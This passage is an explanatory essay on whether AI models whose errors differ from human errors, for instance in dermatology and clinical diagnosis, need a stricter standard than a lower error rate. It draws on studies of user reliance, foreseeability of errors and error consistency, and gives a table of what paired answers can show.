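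An AI's error pattern can be easy to learn even if it is unlike people's. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that failed on either the simplest or the most complex of ten diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded. Average bids fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.21 after five, but did not differ significantly between errors on easy diagrams ($0.23) and hard ones ($0.25). Anthis and colleagues suggest that reliance may depend on how clearly users understand a tool's limits.

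### Whether unfamiliar errors justify a stricter standard

Suppose a model makes fewer errors than the people it would replace, but many of its errors are ones people would not make. Should it have to meet a stricter standard than a lower error rate?

Experts partly adapt their errors to how severe the consequences would be. Cino and colleagues note that dermatologists lean towards diagnosing malignant conditions, because missing a melanoma is much more dangerous than a false alarm. Training a model only to maximise accuracy counts both errors equally, so the model's errors could cause more harm than a dermatologist's even if there are fewer of them.

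Whether people can anticipate a model's errors also matters. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that are perfect at arithmetic, one of which can also do advanced calculus but not basic calculus. That model is at least as good as the other on every question. But if users see it solve advanced problems and then trust it with all of mathematics, it will make more errors in use than the other. An error rate on a fixed test doesn't measure this effect.

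The main counterargument is that patients care about total harm, and a stricter standard could increase it by keeping a better model out of use. In the example from Amoei and colleagues, only the model is wrong on 60 cases and only the clinician is wrong on 80, so replacing the clinician would prevent 80 errors and introduce 60 new ones. If the errors they share do equal harm whoever makes them, the replacement is worthwhile, even though the model's own errors are unfamiliar, unless those errors are on average more than a third more harmful than the clinician's.

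When a model works alongside a clinician, it helps if the two make errors on different cases. Steyvers and colleagues point out that advice should be as independent as possible of the person's own judgement, whereas researchers who model human vision want a model that makes the same errors people do.

Error consistency can test some of the premises in this dispute but not others.

| Premise | What paired answers can show | What else is needed |
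|---|---|---|
| The model fails where people succeed | How many cases only the model gets wrong | Nothing, if the cases are representative |
| A person would catch the model's errors | Whether she gets those cases right when working alone | A test in which she sees the model's answer first |
| The model would catch human errors | How many human errors it gets right | Evidence that people follow it when it is right |
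| Different models would fail together | κ between the models | Data on which models people use, and where |
| The model's errors do more harm | Nothing, since every error counts equally | A rating of each error's consequences |
| People cannot foresee the errors | Only whether human difficulty is a good guide | Predictions by the people who will supervise the model |

The case for a stricter standard depends mostly on the premises about harm and foresight, and κ measures neither directly. Regulators could address harm without asking whether an error is human-like. Amoei and colleagues propose a separate, tighter limit on joint errors where serious harm is possible. A similar limit on the model's own errors would apply to a missed melanoma whether or not a dermatologist would also have missed it.
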